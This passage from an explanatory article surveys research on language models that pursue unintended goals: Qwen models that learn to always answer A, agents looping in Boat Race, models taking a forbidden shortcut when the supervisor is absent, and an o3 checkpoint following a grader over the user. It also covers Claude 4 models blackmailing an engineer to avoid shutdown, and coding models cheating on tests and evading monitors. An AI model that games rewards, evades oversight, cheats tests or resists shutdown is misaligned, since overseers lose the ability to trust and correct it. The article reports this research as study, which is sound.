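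After training on the version with a fixed position, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the questions right, which is about chance. The control model got 67 per cent right. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept high accuracy under the same reward.

Many of the models that chose A could still do the mathematics. In one answer, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then selected A. A second language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the right answer but selected a wrong one in 66 per cent of test questions, compared with 6 per cent for the control. As in CoinRun, the model kept the ability but no longer used it for the intended goal.

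The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the small Qwen model chose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the control. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to help choose a career, with killing people for money as option A and honest work as option B. It chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts. When they swapped the options, it never chose killing, so it had learned to prefer a position rather than violence. After 200 further updates on questions with varied positions, it still chose killing in 70 per cent of attempts when killing was option A.

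The experiment made the shortcut of always choosing A unusually easy to learn. The shortcut was correct on every training question, and in the first stage of training the models had to answer with only a letter and no written reasoning. For a small model, always choosing A is much easier than solving a word problem in one step. This may help explain why larger models resisted the shortcut, though Mishra and colleagues did not test that explanation.

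### Useless keys and a boat that never finishes

A goal can also come from a model's earlier training. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b small mazes drawn in text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did successfully every time.

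They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, and 97.2 per cent of its moves were optimal, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75 per cent were towards the key. In another set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

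Unlike the game agents that collected extra keys, gpt-oss-20b was not trained in these mazes. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always suppress this association. The effect is small, but it shows that stating a goal does not remove every competing goal.

For ordinary mazes without keys, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal state. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were rough, but many mistakes probably came from an inaccurate internal picture of the maze rather than from pursuing a different goal.

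In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of simple test environments, into text. In most of their experiments, the prompt deliberately gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the possible actions, so the models had to infer the goal much as a CoinRun agent does. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps around a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini instead stepped back and forth over one arrow. A separate score, hidden from the models, measured progress around the track and had a maximum of roughly 45 to 50.

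Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length before acting, scored 48.4 without that instruction. For these models, working out the goal mattered at least as much as reading it in the prompt.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models in four of the environments. In Boat Race, the models settled into the back-and-forth loop and earned a visible reward of about 22, with a hidden score near zero. They never tried a full lap, and the visible reward would barely have favoured one, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned only about 24 by completing laps. In another environment, Absent Supervisor, a forbidden shortcut incurs a penalty only while a supervisor is present, and the models learned to take it when the supervisor was away. More exploration would not have solved that problem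 either, because the visible reward was higher on the forbidden path.

The researchers tried several remedies:

- Larger models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, still fell into the Boat Race loop. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score rose to about 25, but its visible reward was about 40.
- Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference in the two environments where they tried it.
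- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the forbidden short cut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two did not help there either.
- A small entropy bonus left the shortcuts in place, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

They did not train any model with the goal in its prompt, so these results do not show whether stating the goal would have prevented the models from entering the loop during training.

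### Following the instruction or the grader

Besides reinforcing particular shortcuts, reinforcement learning may teach a model to look for whatever earns reward and put that above the instruction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late stage of training at OpenAI. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4.

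One example cannot show how common this is, and a model may follow a grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the paper behind the post, therefore defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Then

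grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers ordinary loops

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap would be 30 points. A model that follows the user instead has a negative gap. Comparing two opposite copies rules out the explanation that the documents simply made comprehensions more familiar.

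Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gap between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed close to zero. In a model based on gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the gap from 33 to 86 points. The o3 result comes from a single run and was measured on harmless coding preferences, but the model's honesty also depended much more on what it had learned about the grader late in the run than early in it.

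A related post, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reports that late in this kind of training a model more often followed a hint about what earned reward than a direct instruction. It sometimes did so even when the prompt emphatically forbade it or warned that people would review its reasoning. The released o3 did so less often than the late training version, perhaps because of safety training in between. The tests targeted conflicts between the instruction and the reward, which may be rare in ordinary use. But the results count against the idea that a model that understands its instruction will necessarily keep following it as reinforcement learning continues.

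### Where default goals come from

Pretraining gives a model default goals as well as abilities. Some of these goals are useful, such as answering the question in the prompt. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether they could change such defaults by fine-tuning pretrained models on invented documents. Some documents described a Claude that always respects the user's intent, and others described a Claude driven to maximize reward. The first kind made models less likely to cheat for reward, the second made them more likely, and these changes often lasted through later training.

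Brown and Young trained maze agents on one object and then on a second, and found that the agents stayed attracted to features of the first. Their simple account of how earlier goals shape later ones may not apply to language models, because the maze agents see images and get no instructions. The researchers gave each object a single score, and these scores predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out when calculating them. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to compare in training.

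Brown and Young model this process by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. The table shows a simplified case in which that level is 1 and the agent learns every feature equally fast.

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
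| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the agent already values crosses at 0.5, so training adds only another 0.5, split between black and the cross shape. The agent ends up valuing red more than black, even though its most recent goal was black. Agents in the experiments also learned to value the second goal's other feature much less when they already valued the feature both goals shared. The order of training explains only part of the pattern, because a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

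If something similar holds for language models, reinforcement learning on a thousand repositories will mostly strengthen whichever existing habit earns the reward. That would reinforce fault repair in a model that already tends to do it, but it could also reinforce cheating in a model that has seen a few hundred examples of it.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggested that its training had included few harmful requests, so the goal of giving informative answers fitted that training as well as the intended goal did. They were unsure, because raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded such answers.

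Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis of a more serious failure in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one transcript, the prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model reasoned that it could not do so if it no longer existed. It was following its stated goal, but the prompt did not specify which means were unacceptable. Most of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and the researchers think the model fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

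Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations much like the tests, in which the assistant never took the harmful option. The next table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful behaviour, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22 |
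| Situations like the tests, with harmless responses | 30 million tokens | 15 |
| The same kind of situations, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3 |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1 |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1 |

In the last set, a person asks for help with a difficult situation, for example one where they could reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and uses no tools. This training matched the best result on the tests with less than 1/28 as much text, and it produced the best score for overall misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations. Training on situations like the tests nearly eliminated the harmful behaviour in those tests but did not improve the audit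 results.

Training on ten thousand similar dilemmas taught the model how to behave in those dilemmas, while training on the advice seems to have taught it something more general. The subject of the advice was not enough by itself, since the rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for it. Kutasov and colleagues think examples work better when they explain why an action is right. Most of their comparisons used supervised fine-tuning, but they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

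They also tried to change the default directly. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs, none of which described the tests, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Harmful behaviour in the tests also fell faster when the reinforcement learning environments included more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed.

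Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested a similar approach in that situation in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation, and then on coding environments where cheating earned reward. They evaluated it on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating.

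Without training on the constitution, the model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it on other prompts during the coding training did not reduce the cheating. Giving a reason for each rule in the constitution made little difference. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. But on short writing tasks quite unlike the coding environments, the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original model after the same training.
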